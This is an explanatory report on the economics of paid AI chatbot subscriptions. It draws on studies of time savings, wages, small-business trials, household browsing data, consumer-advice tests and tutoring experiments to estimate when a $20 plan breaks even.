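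Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay among daily users either, or among people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Software developers, who negotiate their pay individually, did no better than teachers, whose pay is mostly set by national agreements. They suggest that some workers may accept the same pay because AI makes their job easier or more interesting. Some workers may also overestimate how much time they save.

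The Danish study's 2% margin is narrow for a study of wages but large compared with the price of a subscription. A full-time worker on the median US wage of $24.51 an hour earns about $4,250 a month before tax, and 2% of that is $85. At a tax rate of 30%, a raise of only 0.7% would pay for a $20 plan, and the study couldn't detect an effect that small.

Even that raise looks unlikely for most people. In the Danish survey, 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. Users reported an average effect of between 0% and 0.5%, depending on their occupation and what their employer did to support AI. At the median US wage, 0.5% is about $21 a month before tax. After tax it's about $15, which is less than the subscription costs.

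Changing occupation may be a better route to higher pay. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the pay of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed Danes. But Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group included people who had kept the same occupation. People often switch because the new occupation pays better, so the 12 points don't measure what the chatbot contributed. Some may also have started using a chatbot because they needed help in a new role.

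### Work that lands on colleagues

When one person saves time with AI, someone else may have to spend time fixing the result. In the BetterUp survey, about 40% of respondents had received poor AI-made work in the previous month, and each case took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, based on respondents' own estimates of time and pay. At the median US wage, an average case costs about $45, more than two months of a $20 plan.

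The respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was to blame, and colleagues sent each other poor work before chatbots existed, so AI may not have caused all of the lost time. Still, if a typical Danish user, who saves 5.2 hours a month, sent out one such document a month, a colleague would spend the equivalent of more than a third of those hours cleaning it up.

In the Danish survey, 4% of people who had never used a chatbot for work said that AI had given them extra work. Among teachers in this group, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI. Among chatbot users, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI when their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with roughly 18% when their employer promoted it. About 35% of the new tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26%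 involved fitting AI into how the workplace operates.

Some of this extra work may disappear once workplaces settle on rules and routines. But people will still have to check drafts for as long as their colleagues send them without reading them carefully.

### The same two hours for three people

Suppose the $20 plan saves an office worker two hours a month more than the free version would. The worker earns $30 an hour and pays 30% tax on each extra dollar. The worker also values free time at $17.40 an hour, which is 58% of the wage, the ratio Mas and Pallais found for unemployed job applicants. The value of the two hours depends on who pays for the plan and how the saved time is used.

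| Who pays, and what happens to the two hours | Value to the payer | Net gain a month |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly employee: the manager fills the time with other work | $0 | −$20 |
| Hourly employee: goes home early and loses the pay | $34.80 of free time, minus $42 of after-tax pay | −$27.20 |
| Salaried employee: leaves two hours earlier | $34.80 | $14.80 |
| Salaried employee: keeps a quarter of the time | $8.70 | −$11.30 |
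| Employer: both hours go into useful work | $60 | $40 |
| Employer: a third of the time goes into breaks | $40 | $20 |
| Employer: both hours go into useful work, but one poor document costs a colleague 1 h 51 min | $4.50 | −$15.50 |
| Employer: the employee leaves two hours earlier | $0 | −$20 |

The hourly employee loses money in both cases and is worse off when the time saved shortens the shift. A bonus for finishing more work or permission to take the saved time as paid breaks would change that. The salaried employee needs to keep about 57% ($20 / $34.80) of the two hours to break even. That is well above what the Korean study and the Copilot trial suggest is typical, but it is realistic for someone whose manager cares only that the work gets done.

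An employer needs only 40 minutes of useful work a month to cover the same price. The table uses the wage as the value of an hour's work, but that hour may be worth more to the company, or less if the worker has nothing useful left to do. If the employer buys the subscription and the employee spends a third of the saved time on breaks, the employer still gains $20 after paying for it, and the employee gets 40 minutes of rest. So an office worker who wants a better chatbot for work has good reason to ask the employer to buy it.

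In the Danish survey, about 38% of workers had a chatbot provided by their employer. For them, a personal plan is worth buying only if it is better than that tool, which may already be better than the free version. Another 6% worked where the employer banned chatbots, so a personal plan would not help them at work.

An employee without such a tool can use the survey results as a rough check. At the Korean average, AI saves a user 6.6 hours a month. If the user keeps a third of that as free time, it is worth about $38 at $17.40 an hour. For the $20 plan to pay for itself, more than half of the time saved would have to come from features the free version lacks.

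## Does it pay for small businesses and the self-employed?

Unlike most employees, a business owner or a freelancer on fixed fees keeps all the time a subscription saves. But that time is worth something only if it leads to more sales, lower costs or more free time.

Suppose the $20 plan saves a shopkeeper two hours a month more than the free version would. If the shopkeeper has to stay behind the counter until six anyway and spends those hours waiting, the shopkeeper loses $20. If the shopkeeper can go home early and values free time at $14.20 an hour, as in the earlier examples, the net gain is $8.40. If the shopkeeper uses the time to write product descriptions that a freelance copywriter would have charged $60 for, the net gain is $40.

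If a business owner spends the hours saved on selling, only the profit from the extra sales counts toward the cost of the subscription. A shop that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for its goods has to sell $100 more a month to cover a $20 plan.

### How many small firms pay, and what they use AI for

Most small businesses that use AI don't seem to pay for it separately. In Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026), 77% of American small and midsize businesses said in January 2026 that they used AI at least once a month. Intuit, which sells accounting software, also examined payment records from a larger group of its customers. Only 12% of the American firms in that group had paid for a dedicated AI tool at any time from 2021 to 2025.

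Bank records give a slightly higher figure. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) reports that 17.7% of small firms with accounts at the bank had paid for an AI service by the end of 2025. The median payer spent just under $30 a month that year, and a quarter spent about $20 or less. A typical paying business therefore buys roughly one subscription.

People who work alone are less likely to pay for AI, even though they would keep the whole gain. Among firms without employees, 15.3% had paid for it, compared with 26.1% of firms with employees. JPMorganChase suggests that sole proprietors may lack the time and skills to set it up. Some may also find the free version good enough, and the records would leave out anyone who pays from a personal account.

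Of the American businesses that paid for AI in 2024, 86% also paid in 2025, according to Intuit QuickBooks. That figure counts any firm that paid at some point in 2025, even one that cancelled in February, so the share that kept a subscription all year was probably lower.

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few kinds of work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales. Intuit's 77% is much higher partly because Intuit counts any tool with AI in it.

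In January, the American businesses in Intuit's survey used AI most for marketing (45%), customer service (37%) and bookkeeping (35%). OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that, among people who use ChatGPT to run a business, marketing and copywriting made up 26% of activity, customer communication 11%, and legal and compliance questions 10%.

### An AI adviser in Kenya

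A chatbot can also advise an owner on how to run the business, which could change profits far more than an hour saved on emails. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of such advice with 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. The researchers gave 322 owners unlimited access on WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4, and gave the other 318 an online business training guide. They asked all the owners about sales and profits three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

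On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Monthly profit afterwards averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings in the AI group and 25,699 in the comparison group. But Otis and colleagues found that businesses that had performed below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The loss remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the gain narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence of harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence of benefit.

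The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners followed. Weaker performers more often took generic advice to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger performers picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

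A price cut can greatly reduce profit when margins are thin. A kiosk that buys drinks for 70 cents and sells 300 a month at $1 makes $90. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes 20 cents on each drink instead of 30 and has to sell 450 to earn the same $90. An owner can do this calculation before following advice to cut prices, even without a better chatbot.

Even the 15% gain would only have roughly matched the price of a subscription. The average business made 19,550 shillings a month before the trial, and 15% of that is about 2,900 shillings, or roughly $20 at the exchange rates of the time.

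A newer model than GPT-4 might give fewer generic suggestions, especially if the owner supplies the business's accounts. The trial would also tend to understate the effects of AI advice if many in the comparison group used ChatGPT. According to the trial's appendix, 36% of participants already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but according to the researchers' article, 80% had never used such a tool.

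### Later trials with small firms

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a more recent trial, tested whether firms do better when they know where to use AI. All 515 high-growth startups in the trial received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

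The startups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks than the comparison group. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. If one of ten startups earns $10,000 instead of $1,000 and the other nine still earn $1,000 each, their average revenue is 1.9 times as high. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Kim and colleagues' summary gives no result for profit.

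Both groups had AI, so the trial measured the value of the case studies, not of the AI. It suggests that an owner with a $20 plan could benefit more from spending a few hours finding better uses for it than from buying a more expensive plan. A corner shop may benefit less, because it has fewer processes to reorganise than a fast-growing startup.

Small sellers can also gain when someone else decides how to use AI. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on a large online retail platform over six months in 2023 and 2024. The platform added AI to seven parts of its own service, so sellers didn't need a chatbot subscription. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%, with prices and inputs held constant. Smaller and newer sellers gained more, the opposite of what a reader of the Kenyan results might expect. One likely reason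 is that the platform ran the AI, so inexperienced sellers didn't have to choose between good and bad advice.

Two other trials should provide more evidence. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a registered British trial that runs until the end of December 2026 and includes revenue among its outcomes. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a plan to test whether a short online course on AI improves the performance of very small firms in Chile.

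### Why most firms see no effect

Even if AI saves workers several hours a month, most employers have not noticed an effect on productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected the number of employees. The average estimated effect was a 0.29% rise in productivity. Even if every firm that reported an effect on productivity used AI, only about 16% of users (11 / 69) noticed one.

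The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which the time savings workers report would barely change. American employees in a companion survey used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, counting non-users as zero. If AI cuts the time for that work by 26%, as the US figures for office workers imply, it saves the average employee about 38 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. If employees spend a third of that time on breaks, 1.1% is left. If sales rose in line with useful hours, a firm with $1 million in annual sales would gain at most about $11,000 a year, which an executive could easily miss among changes in prices and demand.

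Sales may not rise even by that much, since answering emails faster doesn't bring in customers by itself. A firm can also benefit in ways that sales per employee doesn't measure, such as staff going home earlier or making fewer mistakes. So workers' reports of saving time can be consistent with executives' reports that sales per employee hasn't changed.

The results for the United States, Britain and Germany give more weight to larger employers, so they don't describe small firms specifically. They also predate most of 2026, when agents improved a lot. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%.

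Small business owners give much more favourable answers. In January 2026, 43% of American AI users in the Intuit QuickBooks survey said AI had increased their revenue and 2% said it had reduced it. In the same survey, 27% reported shorter working days and 8% longer ones, while 29% reported lower costs and 17% higher ones. Intuit asked only AI users, and an owner could report an increase of any size. An owner whose sales are growing may also credit AI for customers who would have come anyway. Average real revenue at American businesses with one to nine employees fell by 3.46% in 2025, according to Intuit's own index. The survey can't show whether AI kept it from falling further.

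Meyer, Sparks and colleagues' (2026) survey of nearly 750 American executives falls between these results. The executives attributed a mean productivity gain of 1.8% to AI in 2025 (*AI Survey Appendix*). The median firm surveyed had 118 employees.

Some of the differences may come from what firms use AI for. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) compared firms that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. The average gain was small, late and short-lived, but firms that used AI for marketing or administration had larger gains that lasted longer. Small businesses already use AI for much the same work.

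*The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, by the payroll company Gusto, found that a 10-percentage-point rise in a firm's "AI exposure" predicted 2.2% more revenue six months later, or about $53,800 a year for a typical firm. Exposure depends on which jobs a firm's staff do, not on whether they use AI, so the figure doesn't measure what a firm gains by using it. The figure also implies annual revenue of about $2.4 million, far more than most people who work alone bring in.

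### Freelancers can lose work to AI as well as save time

When a shopkeeper uses a chatbot instead of hiring a copywriter, the copywriter loses $60. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied demand for freelance work after ChatGPT's release. According to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues, demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These figures don't measure earnings, which also depend on fees and how many freelancers compete for the remaining work.

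Suppose a translator charges fixed fees that come to $50 an hour and has 80 hours of paid work a month. If fees stay the same, a 20% fall in demand costs the translator $800 a month and a 50% fall costs $2,000. A better chatbot couldn't plausibly save the translator enough to make up for the larger loss. But the translator loses that work with or without a subscription, so the lost income shouldn't count as a cost of the $20 plan.

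Lower demand reduces the value of an hour saved. The translator can sell that hour for $50 when clients are waiting, so the $20 plan breaks even if it saves 24 minutes a month. When no clients are waiting, the hour is only free time. If free time is worth 58% of the translator's fee, or $29 an hour, the plan must save 41 minutes a month to break even.

Competition can also lower fees, which passes the gain on to clients. In the 2023 writing trial described earlier, ChatGPT cut the time for a task by 37%. If AI did the same for a ten-hour translation with a $500 fee, the translator would finish in 6.3 hours and earn $79 an hour instead of $50. If rivals using AI push the fee down by 37%, to $315, the translator is back to $50 an hour, and someone who still works by hand earns $31.50.

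In that market, a freelance translator may need AI just to keep the same hourly income. The free version is enough for that if it also cuts the time by 37%.

### A firm with ten people

An employer who buys subscriptions for the whole staff also pays for people who never use them. Suppose a ten-person firm pays $25 a seat each month. Prices for business plans vary, but $25 is the middle of the $20 to $30 range that JPMorganChase gives for entry-level AI subscriptions.

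Ten seats cost $3,000 a year. If each person spends two hours in training, and it takes another ten hours to set up accounts and write rules for customer data, that adds 30 hours of work, or $900 at $30 an hour. The first year then costs $3,900, or $325 a month.

Not everyone will use the tool, and not all the time saved will benefit the firm. According to Trade and Industry Development's *Study: Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026), which reports a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey, six in ten users who finish tasks faster put the time into more and better work. As a rough assumption, the firm therefore gets useful work from 60% of each saved hour, worth $18. The break-even time for each person who uses the tool is:

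**break-even time per user = monthly cost / (number of users × $18)**

The table shows first-year results. In the last column, the firm buys seats and training only for the people who use the tool, and set-up still takes ten hours.

| People who use the tool | Hours each must save a month, with ten seats | Hours each must save a month, with seats only for users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 48 min |
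| 5 | 3 h 37 min | 1 h 57 min |
| 3 | 6 h 1 min | 2 h 8 min |
| 2 | 9 h 2 min | 2 h 22 min |

If a business pays for ten seats but only five people use them, each user has to save about 50 minutes a week to cover the cost. That is achievable if they would otherwise have no AI, since office workers in most of the broader studies saved 5 to 10 hours a month. If only two people use the seats, each has to save more than nine hours a month.

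The comparison with the free version is less favourable. If the paid plan saves each of five users two hours a month more than the free version would, the firm gains $180 worth of useful work a month. After costs, it loses $145 a month in the first year with ten seats and gains $5 with five. Once training and set-up are paid for, the ten-seat firm still loses $70 a month, while the five-seat firm gains $55.

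Extra training costs less than unused seats. Two more hours of training for each of the five users would add $25 a month over the first year, while five unused seats cost $125 a month. Each user would have to save 17 more minutes a month to cover the cost of the training. They could easily do that if the training helps them find better uses for AI, as the case studies did for the startups.

Errors can cost more than either. If relying on the paid tool leads to one bad quote or invoice every three months, and each costs $300, the firm loses another $100 a month. For a firm with five seats and five users, that raises the break-even time from just under two hours to just over three.

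Most of the uncertainty is about who will use the tool and how much it will help them. A firm can let everyone try the free version for a month, with rules about customer data, and buy subscriptions only for people who keep reaching the free version's limits.

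## What do households save in time and money?

About 70% of ChatGPT use was outside work as of mid-2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations on individual accounts. That share has barely changed since. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a newer OpenAI report that puts it at 69%, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and non-work use as in line with past trends.

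About 49% of messages in the 2025 study asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% expressed a feeling or were for fun. Outside work, asking was still the largest category in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making and analysing images and other media made up 7.8% of all messages and was growing fastest. It is one of the few common household uses where the free version's caps still matter.

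These shares count messages, not minutes saved, and someone who chats for fun isn't trying to save time.

### What happened when households adopted ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on time comes from Blank and colleagues, who used browsing records from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences. Households let Comscore record every site they visit on a home computer, and for how long, in return for free software and similar incentives. The data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, though the main estimates use only 42,886 of them.

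The researchers had an AI model sort 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites are those people use for online chores, broadly defined to include shopping, studying and job hunting. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook as leisure, and YouTube as a mix of both.

Simply comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT didn't cause the second change. The researchers needed a reason for adopting ChatGPT that was unrelated to recent events in people's lives, so they used browsing habits from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

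For each website, the AI model listed five main activities and judged how many of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five out of five and Facebook scored zero. A household's "exposure" is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five. The researchers then compared households in the same income bracket, age bracket and metropolitan area but with different exposure, an approach economists call an instrumental variable design.

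Households with one standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between households) were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew about 3.8% more between 2022 and 2024. If ChatGPT is the only reason for that extra growth, the additional 2.5 users in every 100 households must account for all of it. Each one's leisure browsing must then have grown by a very large amount, about 150 log points (0.038 / 0.025 ≈ 1.5).

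A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale. Log points are close to percentages only for small changes. A rise of 150 log points means multiplying by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a household that spent two hours a week on leisure sites would now spend about nine. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, rose by only about 1%.

The extra leisure doesn't seem to come from using ChatGPT for fun. In half-hour periods when someone opened ChatGPT, the household spent 80% of its browsing time on productive sites, compared with about 55% for similar households that never used it. Households that adopted ChatGPT also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines, which a chatbot can often replace.

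### How the researchers got from browsing time to efficiency

None of these figures directly measures time saved. Adopters spent as long on online chores as before, and their total time online rose to about 3.5 times what it had been. The extra leisure hours must have replaced something other than chores on that computer, such as watching television or using a phone.

The researchers infer a saving because adopters spent more time online without adding chores. As Schubert explains in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, people who spend more time online would normally spend at least some of it on productive tasks.

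To find out how much, Blank and colleagues used rain and snow, which keep people indoors and online for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. When bad weather raised total browsing by 10%, productive browsing rose by about 9.3% and leisure browsing by about 13.7%. Productive browsing therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Leisure browsing rose by 151 log points.
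2. At the usual ratio, productive browsing should have risen by about 102 log points.
3. It rose by about 1.
4. The model attributes the missing 101 log points to greater efficiency. That is a factor of about 2.76, or a gain of 176%.

The lower end of the published range, 76%, comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much as it did for chores. That would explain part of the rise in leisure, so less of the rise would be due to faster chores.

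With that assumption, the estimated gain also depends heavily on how quickly extra time online loses its value. The researchers couldn't determine this from the browsing data, so they set the relevant parameter to 0.9, the midpoint of a range from 0.73 to 1.07. Raising it to 1.0 reduces the gain from 76% to 29%, and at 1.07 the gain is less than 2%.

These percentages also don't directly measure increases in speed. They are what the paper calls "scaled" gains, because the model raises the true efficiency factor to a power, which is about 0.16 at the researchers' preferred setting. Solving their formula for the true factor implies that households do chores about 32 times as efficiently at the low end of the range and about 520 times as efficiently at the high end. An hour of chores would take less than two minutes at the low end and about seven seconds at the high end.

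A few tasks may speed up that much. The paper's example is a leaking tap, where a two-minute answer from ChatGPT might replace 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos. But a speedup that large isn't believable as an average for shopping, studying and paying bills. *AI's big productivity boost?*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Blank is a fellow, describes people as 76% to 176% more efficient at these tasks. That range seems more reasonable, but it doesn't match what the formula implies.

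### How far to trust the household study

The model's most likely weak point is that the estimates that go into it are very imprecise. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% interval for leisure browsing from about 11% more to about 18 times as much. For productive browsing, the interval runs from just over a third of the earlier time to nearly three times as much. "Unchanged" therefore means only that the researchers couldn't detect a change, and adopters may have halved or doubled their chore time.

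The records also cover only computers. If a family started doing its banking and shopping on a phone, the model would count the drop in computer time as greater efficiency. Nobody observed what the households got done, either. Someone who compares two insurance quotes instead of six spends less time on the task but may end up with a worse policy.

The design may also have a flaw. Many of the sites that scored highest are for schoolwork, and in 2021 many children still had some lessons online. A family whose teenager has since left school might browse differently in 2024 whether or not it used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing for the types of site each household visited in 2021. They also found no difference in trends during 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened mainly in 2024, when adoption grew quickly. This evidence makes a slow change in family life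 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because their earlier browsing suited it. By the end of 2024, 16% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, and these households were younger and richer than average. A household that mostly watches videos and talks to friends online would have less to gain.

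The study provides evidence that ChatGPT makes some online chores quicker, but it doesn't establish how much quicker. It also covers years when most ChatGPT users didn't pay, so most of those households got any benefit for free.

### Does a chatbot's advice save money?

One successful refund or cheaper contract could pay for a subscription for months. In OpenAI's example, an agent gets $300 back on a television, which would cover 15 months of ChatGPT Plus. But stories about savings come mostly from people who succeeded, because people who spend an evening on a claim and get nothing have less reason to post about it. If one subscriber in 20 gained $300 a year this way, the average gain across all subscribers would be $15 a year, less than one month's fee.

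Tests of chatbots' advice give a better idea of the risks. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. Its write-up, *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, reports overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so ChatGPT's 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

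Some of the errors could have been expensive. The researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit on this tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees as well as to the free government service. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

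In another test, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The tools did best on questions with stable, easily found answers, such as how to pay off debt, and worse on current prices and rules. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two tools gave outdated capital gains tax rates. Several answers contained American information because the question didn't mention Britain, so an American household would probably see fewer of these errors.

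For the Which? article *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT in March 2026 where to put £25,000. It sensibly suggested splitting the money and putting £20,000 of it in a tax-free account. But it also named two banks that supposedly paid 4.5% interest, and one of them paid only 3.75%. Someone who put all £25,000 there would earn £187.50 a year less than they expected. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $244, slightly more than the $240 annual price of a $20-a-month plan.

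The saver could avoid that loss by checking the bank's website, which takes a minute or two. ChatGPT also twice gave Jenkin an outdated deposit protection limit, then corrected it when asked for its source. OpenAI recommends turning on web search for questions like these, and the free version includes it. For prices and rules that change, checking the source probably prevents more errors than paying for a better model.

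Legal advice is harder to check because the user may not know which facts matter. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), legal experts found problems with chatbots' advice in every area they reviewed. The chatbots accepted the user's description of the problem and didn't ask for facts needed to establish a claim or a defence. A tenant who asks for a letter about a late deposit might get a good letter without learning about a stronger claim. The experts also criticised advice that described the law correctly but left out the practical risks of going through the legal process.

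Chatbots may be more useful to people who can judge the answers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food benefits in the United States, reports that a randomised trial found chatbots can help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbot is accurate. A family applying for benefits has less experience with the rules and would find it harder to notice a wrong answer.

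Complaints to companies are a more promising use, because the customer already knows what happened and mainly needs help writing it down. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, who found that people increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints about financial companies. But the free version can also draft letters, with no cap on messages, so a refund won this way is rarely a reason to pay $20.

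### What a student's family gets for its money

For students, saving time can defeat the purpose of an assignment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured how much students learned under the same time limit. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes in supervised computer rooms to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose which rooms allowed AI. Students in those rooms had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and about 70% of them used AI.

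Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, their lead was 3.9 points over the others' average of 50%. That is about 0.4 of a question on a ten-question test, and it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the early gain, but nobody did in the second.

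The benefit seemed to depend on how students used ChatGPT. About 61% of users worked alongside it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9% had it do the work for them. The second group handed in better essays on the day, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without AI. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in the topic.

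A student can ask for explanations with the free version, which now runs a much newer model than GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore a reason to encourage a student to use AI as a tutor, but not to pay for it. The experiment also involved strong students at one college, and a younger child might be more tempted to have the chatbot write the essay.

Families that pay for private tutoring could save much more. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. The study, from the company Handshake AI, covered 2,383 people. Students with AI tutors improved by 0.58 percentage points less on average than those with human tutors, a gap small enough for the researchers to treat the two as equivalent. The AI-tutored students improved by about six percentage points more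 than a comparison group who watched unrelated videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27.

Northcutt and colleagues assumed that a human tutor costs $75 an hour. A family that replaces one such hour a month with a $20 plan saves $55, but it would save the full $75 if the free version worked as well. The study suggests it might, since one of the AI tutors that matched the human tutors used a small model, Gemma 4 31B, that cost about seven cents a session to run. Students also learned about as much from GPT-5.5 Pro, at $21.24 a session, as from another model that cost a twentieth of that.

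Those students were mostly aged 18 to 23, and the researchers excluded sessions in which people made little effort. A 12-year-old who needs someone to keep them working may still need a human tutor. Paying for a subscription makes more sense for a student who often uploads long readings or photos of worksheets, since the free version limits file and image uploads.

### Three hours of online chores a week

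A household might spend three hours a week, or 13 hours a month, comparing prices, paying bills, filling in forms and planning trips. It keeps all the time it saves on these tasks. If it values free time at $14.20 an hour, as in the earlier examples, the $20 plan has to save 84 minutes a month more than the free version to pay for itself.

The table shows how hard that is, depending on how much the free version already saves. The second row assumes AI helps with half the chores, because Blank and colleagues judged that ChatGPT could help with about half the activities on productive sites. It also assumes those chores take 26% less time, the estimate for American office workers' AI-assisted tasks. The last two rows treat 76% and 176% as ordinary gains in speed, which is generous given the problems with those figures.

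| Effect of the free version | Time it saves a month | Value of that time | Chores left | Further cut needed from the $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 13 h | 11% |
| Half the chores take 26% less time | 1 h 41 min | $24 | 11 h 19 min | 12% |
| All chores go 76% faster | 5 h 37 min | $80 | 7 h 23 min | 19% |
| All chores go 176% faster | 8 h 17 min | $118 | 4 h 43 min | 30% |

The more time the free version saves, the less is left for the paid plan to save. If chatbots speed up chores as much as assumed in the last row, the household gains $118 a month from the free version, and the paid plan would have to cut the remaining time by almost a third to be worth buying.

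The break-even time also depends on whether the plan saves or loses the household money. If the plan finds a $10 cut to a monthly bill that the free version would have missed, it needs to save only 42 minutes a month. If the household trusts the paid plan more and makes one extra $100 mistake a year as a result, the break-even time rises to two hours a month.

The agents in the $20 plan are probably the household's best chance of saving another 84 minutes. The browsing records end in 2024, so they don't measure how much time today's agents save. If an agent does two hours of form-filling and price checks a month but needs 40 minutes of instructions and checking, it saves 80 minutes, four short of what the household needs.

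## How much of the gain depends on paying?

Nearly all the studies so far measure the gain from having AI at all, not the extra gain from paying for it. A $20 plan can add a stronger model, higher usage limits, and tools such as agents. Researchers have tested the effect of stronger models much more thoroughly than that of higher limits or extra tools.

### When developers lost a stronger model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off every customer until 1 July. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used those 19 days as a natural experiment. Most of the affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, compared with 80% for Fable 5.

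Hua studied public pull requests written with Claude Code. Some descriptions name the model, so Hua could compare 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua checked whether each pull request was merged within seven days.

The method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups. Suppose the merge rate fell from 94% to 91% among Fable 5 users during the suspension, and from 92% to 90% among the others. The rate fell three points for Fable 5 users and two for the others, so losing the model would account for one point. Hua also adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and the calendar day, and compared the suspension with the periods before and after it. The result is reliable only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

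The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the difference could be due to chance. Developers named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and 27% after it. Adjusting for this partial use gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0). Developers also didn't slow down without Fable 5, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

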